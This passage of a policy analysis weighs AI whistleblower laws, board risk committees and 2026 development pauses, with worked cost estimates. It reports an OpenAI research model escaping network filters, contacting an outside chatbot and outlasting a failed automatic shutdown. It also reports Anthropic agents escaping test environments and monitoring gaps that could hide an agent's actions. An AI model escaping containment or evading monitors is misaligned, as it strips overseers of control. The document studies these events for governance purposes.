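The San Francisco Public Press traced these limits to amendments made in early September 2025, shortly before the law passed. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and board members. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI notes that they do much of the safety testing. Federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. SB 53 does cover warnings made before any harm occurs if the danger is large enough, although the Public Press describes them as unprotected.

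Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that giving these protections to too many people would lead to more misuse, and that developers worried about their trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for public disclosures, but SB 53 does not explicitly protect those. It covers reports to officials and to people inside the company, and it makes the reports officials receive exempt from the state's public records law.

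The law also does little to protect employees' shares. According to the Public Press, it protects salary and benefits but does not mention companies taking back equity. Suppose an employee has $300,000 in pay and $2 million in shares at stake, and puts the chance of retaliation at one in five. Her expected loss is $460,000. A law that restored all of her pay and none of her shares would reduce it only to $400,000.

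New York's protection is broader in one respect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds no whistleblower section in the state's RAISE Act, but New York's general employment law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI says serious harm to a single person can qualify as such a danger.

### What the federal bill would add

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to Policy Soup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

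| | SB 53 with existing California law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees; only some of them for dangers that break no law | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What danger counts | A catastrophic risk | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
| Which violations count | Any violation of law, including SB 53 | Violations of federal law related to AI |
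| Who can receive a report outside the company | Attorney general, federal authorities and, for violations of law, other agencies | Attorney General, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| What a successful employee can get | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs |

The lower threshold for danger is the main improvement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but identify several gaps. As drafted, the bill covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, so a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. An employee who reported a breach of California's SB 53 would have no federal protection, because the bill counts only federal violations. The bill also omits the staff of independent evaluators, who do not work for the developer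 but may see it misreport test results.

The Great American AI Act, a separate draft from June 2026, would protect workers at any employer. But Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* describes its protection as covering reports of violations of federal law, which would leave out most of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

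OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the autumn of 2026. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They told Huo (2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*) that OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken. In October, twenty House Democrats asked the company what the three had shared and why it was a reason to fire them.

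Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect conversations with a researcher at a private organisation, because both cover only disclosures to officials and people inside the company. The dismissed researchers would have a stronger claim under SB 53 if they had warned managers about a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to their being fired. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them over the messages alone. The public facts do not settle which account is right.

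The lawmakers' letter also says that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives answered that slowing the tests down would put the release dates at risk. These employees reached people with the power to act, so another internal channel would have helped only if it led to someone else. A report to the attorney general might have helped, but LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

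94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published an essay criticising its culture and calling for precautions like those in the nuclear industry. A public essay can put pressure on a company, but its author has to leave out the confidential details that an official would most need.

### Evidence from corporate finance

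Financial whistleblowing has a longer record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had filed complaints with the US Labor Department under the act with similar companies that had faced no complaint. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the companies with complaints relative to the others.

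The study measured the effect of a complaint rather than the effect of the law. Employees may complain when a company's conduct is at its worst, and some of those companies would have improved anyway. But the law may also have restrained companies that never faced a complaint, and comparing companies with and without complaints would miss that benefit.

The act's early years also show that a law can fail if it defines too narrowly who is covered. According to Gitau and colleagues, two of the senators behind the act complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Some of these cases may have been weak for other reasons. But Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covered contractors' employees.

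The financial evidence applies best to the parts of SB 53 that resemble financial reporting. A false statement about a model's risks is a violation, like a false statement about profits, and the attorney general can sue over it. The evidence applies poorly to dangers that break no law. An accountant can compare the books with a standard, and a regulator can punish the company if they don't match. But a tester who thinks a model is too dangerous to use may have no agreed standard to cite, and the official who receives her report may have no power to act. In that case the report is useful mainly because it gives the government new information.

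### Are the costs slight?

Winter and Bullock argue that whistleblower protections barely burden companies because they impose "virtually no positive obligations". That is true of the basic rule against retaliation, which costs nothing until somebody brings a claim. But SB 53 requires developers to notify staff of their rights, and large developers must also run the anonymous channel.

Suppose a large developer's channel receives 50 reports a year and each takes 60 hours to investigate. At $500 an hour, that costs $1.5 million. Suppose also that the legal protection leads each year to two groundless lawsuits, which cost $500,000 each to defend, and a 1% chance of a leak that does $100 million of damage. These add an expected $2 million, for a total of $3.5 million a year. All of these figures are guesses, but the total would matter to a company with billions in revenue only if they were far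 too low.

Less complete records could do much more harm. If managers fear that any memo may reach the attorney general, they may write less down or share their memos with fewer people. Companies may also discourage safety staff from talking to outside experts. Nobody seems to have measured these effects at AI developers.

The worked example shows roughly how large the effect would have to be for the legal protection to do more harm than good. Suppose the protection creates a one in fifty chance that someone who would otherwise have stayed silent reveals the catastrophic danger in time. As with the developers' own reports, that is worth $80 million in the catastrophic future. The incident log and the tests together prevent $1.7 billion of harm in the same future. If thinner records made them 5% less effective, the loss would be $85 million, which is more than the protection is worth.

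Winter and Bullock's claim therefore holds for legal bills but is unproven for record-keeping. A 5% loss seems high for a law that protects only confidential reports about serious dangers, especially since developers need good records to fix their own models. A loss that large would be more plausible if the law also protected employees who gave internal documents to the press.

### When a narrow protection does harm

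An employee may speak up because she has heard that the law protects whistleblowers, then discover that it does not protect her. The Public Press says that SB 53's dense wording gives a misleading impression of broad protection. The law lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but it protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause". An employee who used the channel as the law allows could therefore have no claim under the retaliation provision if the company identified and punished her.

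Companies may find it easy to identify an anonymous reporter, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. Removing the name from a report does little to hide who wrote it if the report describes a test that only three people saw. In-house lawyers who run an internal reporting channel owe their duty to the company, which may put people off using it.

Mistreating one employee can silence many others. In *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Dent (2026) reports that the three researchers warned their dismissal could have a "chilling" effect on staff. If a narrow law persuades ten more people to speak up, but the company fires one of them and eleven others who would have spoken up stay silent as a result, the law has reduced the number of warnings. No one has counted either group at an AI company, so SB 53 could be having this effect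 without officials knowing. The attorney general's first annual summary of whistleblower reports, due in January 2027, will include only the people who came forward.

A cheap remedy is to tell people which protections they have. SB 53 lets a developer meet its duty to notify staff by posting a notice at work, which employees without the full protection will also read. The developer can instead send a yearly written notice to each covered employee, which shows who the company thinks is covered. Developers should use the written notice and tell everyone else which reports remain risky for them. The attorney general could also publish a broad reading of "covered employee". Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, similarly argue that the state's interpretation could make up for much of the law's weakness.

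Broad legal protection for confidential reports to government is low-regret. It costs $2 million a year and brings a benefit of $80 million in the catastrophic future, so it breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is 2.5%, or 5% if thinner records cancel half the benefit. SB 53's narrower protection is also low-regret if employees know its limits. If they don't, it is unclear whether the protection would do more good than harm.

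The anonymous channel is nearly no-regret for a large developer. At the earlier estimate of $500,000 for each hour that a system failure idles researchers, it pays for itself by preventing three hours of downtime a year, as long as the incident log would not have prevented the same failures. Its reports also have to reach someone who can overrule the managers responsible for the problem. If they go to those managers instead, the company gains little, and employees who trust the channel may delay going to an official who could help.

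## Board oversight of risk

A company's directors can overrule its managers, because they appoint the chief executive and can dismiss one who ignores them. But most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the managers they oversee. A board that wants to control risk needs a reliable way of hearing bad news and enough power to act on it. In practice, this usually comes down to four arrangements:

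- a committee of directors with a written remit, which states the risks it must examine and how often it meets
- regular information from below, such as test results, serious incidents and employees' anonymous concerns
- a chief risk officer, meaning a senior executive responsible for risk across the whole company, who reports to the board
- power to delay a release until the committee is satisfied

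The first two measures take little work. A company can write a remit in a week, and its test reports and incident log already contain much of the information. Changing whom the risk officer reports to is also easy, but it takes some authority away from the chief executive, who can no longer decide alone what the directors hear. The power to delay shifts the most authority, because it lets part-time directors hold up the company's most valuable product.

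Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* describes American rules under which the risk officer of a bank with at least $50 billion in assets would report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

In 2015, listeria in ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, killed three people. The company recalled all its products and nearly went bankrupt. A shareholder sued the directors in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated. Directors of companies incorporated there must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for overseeing the company's main risks and then pay attention to it. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case.

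A lower court dismissed the suit, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, because it thought the complaint questioned only how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not whether the company had one. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed in June 2019, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Before the outbreak, according to JD Supra, the directors had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing about food safety from managers and no schedule for discussing it. The complaint also alleged that food safety problems had been getting worse, and Mondaq notes that no record showed the board ever discussing them.

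Blue Bell had nominally complied with federal food safety rules, but the court held that this did not show the board was monitoring safety. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that files every report the law requires while its directors read none of them.

The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find the directors liable. Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) notes that the court recognised how hard such claims are to plead and prove. The shareholder's case was unusually strong because the board seemed to have done nothing. A board can therefore protect itself from liability fairly well with a committee, a timetable and careful minutes, even if these make nobody safer. The law gives directors a much stronger reason to adopt these cheap arrangements than to adopt more expensive ones.

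In 2021 another Delaware court let a similar claim proceed against the directors of Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had no regular way of hearing about it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. That must have made the case less of a warning to other boards.

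In both cases, the board received too little information. The cases are poor evidence that a committee would have prevented the deaths, because nobody knows what the directors would have done with more information.

### Risk oversight at banks in the financial crisis

Banks offer better evidence, because many went through the crisis of 2007 and 2008 with different arrangements for overseeing risk. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored 72 large American bank holding companies on an index with six components. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more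 often than average.

The study's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it, as well as fewer bad loans and higher returns. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5% to 13% less tail risk. The average fall on a bad day was 4.7%, so the shares of a bank with the higher score would have fallen 4.1% to 4.4%, a modest but worthwhile improvement.

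Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at whom the risk officer reported to at 85 large banks. The officer reported to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value in the 18 months from July 2007. After allowing for differences such as size and capital, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose officer reported to the board than at banks with neither arrangement, and about 28 points lower at banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. These differences are very large, but they depend on only thirteen banks, so a few unusual ones could account for them.

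The same study suggests that just having a risk committee did not help. In one estimate, having a committee was associated with a share return 31 percentage points lower, and each meeting per year with a return about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee did as well as a bank without one only if the committee met more than six times a year, and the average committee met about four times. A committee that seldom meets is unlikely to do that much damage, so perhaps some banks with serious problems set up a committee and then made little use of it.

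Aebi and colleagues also warn that stronger risk oversight may reduce a bank's performance in normal times. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that in ordinary years, banks with higher scores earned more on their assets, and their share returns were no different from those of other banks.

### Do cautious companies simply choose stronger oversight?

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer. It would then do well in a crisis even if the officer had no effect. Ellul and Yerramilli tested this explanation with an earlier shock, the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks adjust their oversight to the dangers they face, the banks that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened theirs most afterwards. They did not, and their oversight remained weaker than other banks' over the next decade. This fits the idea that a lasting company culture determines both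 how much risk a bank takes and how strong its oversight is.

To separate the effect of oversight from that of a bank's attitude to risk, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's oversight score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their oversight after 1998. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower risk, which makes it less likely that a change in the bank's own attitude explains the result. But banks of similar size may have had other things in common, including their response to a 1999 law that let banks expand into new kinds of business.

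Hines and Peters (2015), in *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, compared financial institutions that chose to form a risk committee between 1994 and 2008 with those that did not. They found no consistent improvement in risk or profit soon afterwards, and concluded that the committees served mainly to make the institutions look responsible. Institutions with more debt and poorer financial reporting were more likely to form one, which suggests that some troubled banks wanted to appear in control.

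A compulsory rule is a better test because it forces committees on companies that had not chosen them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises a study by the economists Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen. They compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied and with banks just below the $10 billion threshold. Of their 120 statistical tests, 3% showed significantly lower risk after the change, 14% showed significantly higher risk and 83% showed no significant difference. The economists concluded that the rule had no effect on risk.

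An increase in risk would not necessarily mean that a committee had failed because, as the economists point out, a bank that trusts its oversight may decide that it has been too timid. Their data end in 2018, so they cover no banking crisis after the rule took effect. The study is strong evidence that compulsory committees did not make banks safer in calm years, but weaker evidence about how those banks would cope with a crisis.

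Other researchers disagree even about the calm years. Jiang and Ji (2023), in *Risk management committee and bank performance*, studied the same law with a different statistical method and found that the new committees did reduce risk. The effect was stronger when members were independent and the committee met more often. Whichever study is right about the average effect, the studies that looked at meetings found better results where committees met often, so a rule that only requires a committee to exist probably leaves out the more important requirement, that it meet often.

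Drexel LeBow, the business school where one of the four economists works, suggests that their result may also have arisen because the banks that benefit from a risk committee already had one. If so, a law requiring AI developers to form risk committees would mainly affect companies that expect little benefit from them and have a strong incentive to keep them passive.

Dodd-Frank may also have helped banks even without a crisis. It required banks with more than $10 billion in assets to separate their risk committee from their audit committee, which checks the accounts. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2023) found that banks' financial reporting improved after the split. An AI developer that makes its audit committee responsible for model safety may therefore get worse accounts as well as weak oversight of its models.

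### Expert directors and the people they serve

Directors often lack the knowledge to challenge managers. In 69% of the yearly records that Ellul and Yerramilli collected, no independent director on the bank's risk committee had ever worked in finance. AI companies will probably find it even harder to recruit expert directors, because few people understand frontier AI and many of those who do already work for a developer or own shares in one.

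Expertise may not be enough. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau and Thum, 2024) reports that German banks with more competent supervisory boards lost less in the crisis. But in some of Aebi and colleagues' estimates, US banks with more directors from banking or insurance did worse. They also cite research showing that banks with more financial expertise on their boards took more risk before the crisis and earned more until it came. Experts can recognise a danger sooner, but they may also be more comfortable accepting it.

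The American banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis either, and sometimes did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed managers to take risks that shareholders wanted at the time. This is a serious problem for AI, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. A board that faithfully represents shareholders could approve a release that is a good bet for them but a terrible one for everyone else.

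### The boards of AI developers

Stelling and colleagues looked for signs of independent oversight in twelve developers' safety frameworks. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% each for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the frameworks often left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. A company may have better arrangements than its framework describes, but its staff also need to know who can veto a decision.

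In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. Under the Preparedness Framework, however, executives still make release decisions and the committee oversees them, so the power to delay helps only if the directors notice a problem.

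OpenAI's history gives reasons to doubt that a board will have the information and authority it needs to oversee risk. Helen Toner, a former director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute showed that directors with full legal authority can lose to a chief executive whom employees and investors support, though it was not about a particular release.

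In 2023 Anthropic tried to address the problem of whom directors serve by setting up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its directors, rising to a majority. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Its directors now also answer to public shareholders, who can sell their shares if a delay hurts profits and sue if a safety failure does. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board has the final say and also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing. A warning from a DeepMind researcher has to pass through several layers of management to reach that board.

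Outsiders can't easily tell whether directors have ever used a power to delay a release, because a successful objection may look like an ordinary schedule change. Even OpenAI's halts in 2026 do not show that its directors would overrule its executives, since executives can order a halt themselves. The public would learn far more from a yearly count of the releases that the committee reviewed, questioned and delayed than from the committee's charter, and publishing the count would reveal few secrets.

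Current law does more to inform boards about risk than to give them authority over it. METR explains that the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires companies to give the people who oversee risk enough resources and access to information. The code also asks companies to keep risk staff independent. Neither the code nor SB 53's quarterly reports of anonymous concerns gives directors a veto.

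### Slow decisions and shared blame

A board is too slow to deal with an emergency. OpenAI's responders took hours to begin stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, and a board of part-time directors would probably not have been faster. Staff therefore need their own authority to stop a dangerous test. Directors are better placed to decide on a release, since a company can usually give them several days' notice, and to ask afterwards why no one acted on a warning.

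A committee can also make everyone feel less responsible. Managers may treat its approval as permission, while the directors on it assume the managers have checked the details. Other board members may stop thinking about risk because the committee handles it. One remedy is to have the risk officer sign a written recommendation before each release and the directors record their reasons if they reject it.

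A veto also gives managers a motive to soften bad news. The committee can reduce this problem by getting test results directly from the risk officer and requiring its own consent before anyone dismisses that officer or cuts their pay.

### A committee that listens and a committee that can stop a release

Suppose four directors each spend 15 days a year on a committee at $10,000 a day, and staff spend 2,000 hours preparing papers at $500 an hour. The committee costs $1.6 million a year. A committee that only receives reports can still change managers' minds. Suppose, as in the testing example, that tests catch a catastrophic danger seven times in ten, that managers would release the model anyway in one of every five such cases, and that the committee would talk them out of it one time in ten. The committee then prevents the release in 1.4% of catastrophic futures. The long pause in the worked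 example gains $4 billion in such a future, so the committee is worth $56 million there and breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is about 3%.

On these figures, a committee that receives reports is low-regret if it meets often and asks questions that managers have to answer. A symbolic committee is not low-regret, because it costs nearly as much and prevents nothing. It could even do harm if managers relied on it and let their tests become less effective. Testing prevents $1.5 billion of damage in the catastrophic future, so a 4% drop in its effectiveness would add $60 million of damage, which is more than the committee's whole benefit.

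A committee that can stop a release needs better advice. A risk officer and two specialists would add $3 million a year, bringing the total to $4.6 million a year. Suppose this committee blocks half of the dangerous releases that managers would otherwise allow, but also stops a harmless model once every five years. Each day of delay costs $16 million, based on the earlier estimate of $480 million for 30 days. The table shows the chance of catastrophe at which the committee breaks even.

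| Length of a mistaken stop | Managers ignore one bad result in five | Managers ignore one in two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 7% | 3% |
| 30 days | 36% | 14% |

The power to stop a release is low-regret only if the committee can correct its mistakes within days and managers are likely to ignore bad results. If a mistaken stop lasts a month, supporters can justify the power only if they think the danger is high or trust the managers very little. A company can keep stops short by agreeing beforehand which test results allow the committee to stop a release, and by having specialists ready to repeat the test.

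The two most important numbers are how often managers would ignore a serious warning and how often directors would oppose them, and the bank studies cannot supply either. A developer could begin to estimate both by giving its managers and directors realistic test results for a fictional model with an approaching launch date, and recording what each group decides.

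## Pauses and delayed releases

A pause fails the no-regret test more clearly than any other safety practice, as the $1 billion pause did in the worked example. Pausing may still be right if the danger is real.

"Pause" can mean several things. A developer can stop some of its work for days or weeks after an incident while it fixes the problem. A government can order a company to withdraw a model that people already use. Companies and governments can also plan to slow all frontier AI development for a year or more. In 2026 OpenAI halted work twice and the US government forced one withdrawal, but a planned slowdown is still only a proposal.

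### OpenAI's halts in August and September

Many developers promise in their safety policies to stop development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's policy, as Fortune quotes it, is to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. When tests in August suggested that its Astra model might have reached that level, OpenAI slowed work on the model rather than halting it, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

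On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

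A month later, on 20 September, a research model found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI abandoned that run and planned a new one. It also halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept working.

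During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that corrected versions of Brotli are now available. Fixing Brotli is useful even if AI never becomes dangerous, although OpenAI could have run the same search without stopping its training.

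The August pause did not make OpenAI's research systems secure. But the September escape was milder than the Hugging Face break-in, and staff knew about it within minutes, so the new monitoring may have helped. Outsiders cannot easily check the repairs. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its live safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two groups had not verified this.

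OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Delaying a release is less disruptive than withdrawing the model later, since no customer has built anything on it yet.

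After its own agents escaped from test environments, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to a Chinese news article, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). At $1 million a year each, the rate assumed earlier for specialists, those engineers cost $12.5 million a month, not counting the value of the products they would otherwise have built.

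### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked with officials on its safeguards and added a classifier that blocks attempts to exploit the models (Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*). The department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The models began to return the next day.

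The government did not explain why it had acted. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the restrictions followed the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that the company had still not learned the reason. The new filter may have addressed the government's concern, or it may have had little to do with it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal prevented any harm because they do not know what officials feared.

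### What the 2026 pauses cost

Neither company has published a figure for its losses. At the earlier estimate of $16 million for each day that a new model is late, and if each day of stopped work delayed a model by one day, the totals would be:

| Episode | Length | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | 19 days | $304 million |
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | $224 million |
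| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | $176 million |

The figures for OpenAI are probably too high, because some work continued and idle computers can sometimes do other jobs. In early September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Any research computers that could have served those customers would have earned money during a pause. The figure for Anthropic may be too low, because it omits the trouble of moving work off a model that suddenly becomes unavailable.

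The September halt would break even if carrying on had about a 3% chance of leading to a $6 billion catastrophe that the repairs prevented. That is not an extreme estimate for a company whose model has just escaped and whose automatic shutdown has just failed. If carrying on would have been harmless, the halt would lose about half a per cent of the assumed developer's annual sales, which is bearable. A short halt after a serious incident is therefore low-regret if the company knows what it needs to repair and resumes once it has done so.

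### The case for slowing the whole frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means controlling how fast AI development becomes automated. It did not ask for an immediate pause.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called for slower progress in capabilities because of the Hugging Face break-in and because AI models were starting to help build their successors. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would give researchers time to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The heads of OpenAI, Google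 DeepMind and xAI supported him.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. The law would also control the overall pace of frontier AI development and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

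The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has worked out in more detail how a government might do this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with few exceptions, so that they could not easily disguise other research as safety.
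3. A limit on which models may do AI research. For example, companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would check.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk ceiling the best option in principle, because companies could move quickly whenever they had good evidence of safety. It is also the hardest to run, because assessors would have to agree on a risk estimate, and forecasters' estimates now differ by orders of magnitude. The example ceiling of 1% a month is not especially cautious either, since it adds up to a risk of about 11% over a year.

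### Lost benefits, rivals and concentrated power

A slowdown delays the benefits of better models. Someone who dies of a disease during the extra year gains nothing from a safer cure later. Amodei takes this seriously because he trained as a biologist and joined the field hoping to cure diseases, but he replies that progress would still be fast. The AI Futures Project's first two options also give customers a larger share of existing computing power. People would get more use out of today's models while they waited for better ones, and this would make up for some, but not all, of the lost benefit.

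Chinese companies might catch up while American ones slow down. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called Amodei's appeal fearmongering and said that China had no plans to slow. Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Amodei would keep export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China on safety.

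The strength of this reply depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders. If most of it does, the followers will slow down when the leaders do. If they rely mainly on their own research, a year's pause could use up the entire American lead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that rivals can match frontier abilities within months, so restrictions gain little time and governments should focus on resilience. They are writing about keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but a research slowdown that depends on a few companies has the same weakness. Slowing down and building resilience can also work together, since a few extra months are more useful to a society that uses them to strengthen its defences.

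**Concentrated power.** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to Amodei's appeal by warning that a handful of organisations must not control AI. Rules that slow everybody tend to protect whoever is ahead. Competitors that agree to slow down also risk breaking antitrust law, and TechSpot reports that the public calls for a slowdown have already helped trigger a lawsuit. A law requiring a slowdown would avoid the antitrust problem but give the government more power. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that such powers would keep growing as models improve. They point to the American government's attempts, later abandoned, to restrict encryption, which now protects online banking.

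Supporters of pacing can answer that fixed rules leave officials little discretion. An auditor checking whether a company gave 70% of its computing power to customers doesn't have to decide whether the company's models are dangerous. Lifland and colleagues admit that their preferred risk ceiling is less robust to a malicious or incompetent government. The June withdrawal, for which the government gave no public reason, makes this objection harder to dismiss.

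### A model of where the computing power should come from

Slowing the frontier is only one way to give safety research more time and resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares it with taking computing power from customers. The model has one company that divides its computers between capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator who wants to make a loss of human control over AI as unlikely as possible. The regulator can take only a limited amount of service from customers and cannot delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. The main assumptions are:

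- The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts.
- Computing power doubles every six months. If the company halves the share it gives to capability research, progress slows to about 71% of its previous pace.
- Some of the danger builds up for as long as a capable model is in use, and some comes with each increase in capability. Slowing down therefore lengthens people's exposure to the models that already exist.
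- Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger, so early research is worth more.
- At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, or 25% in a milder version. Gan does not estimate these figures but takes them as given, and bases much of the scenario on the AI Futures Project's work.

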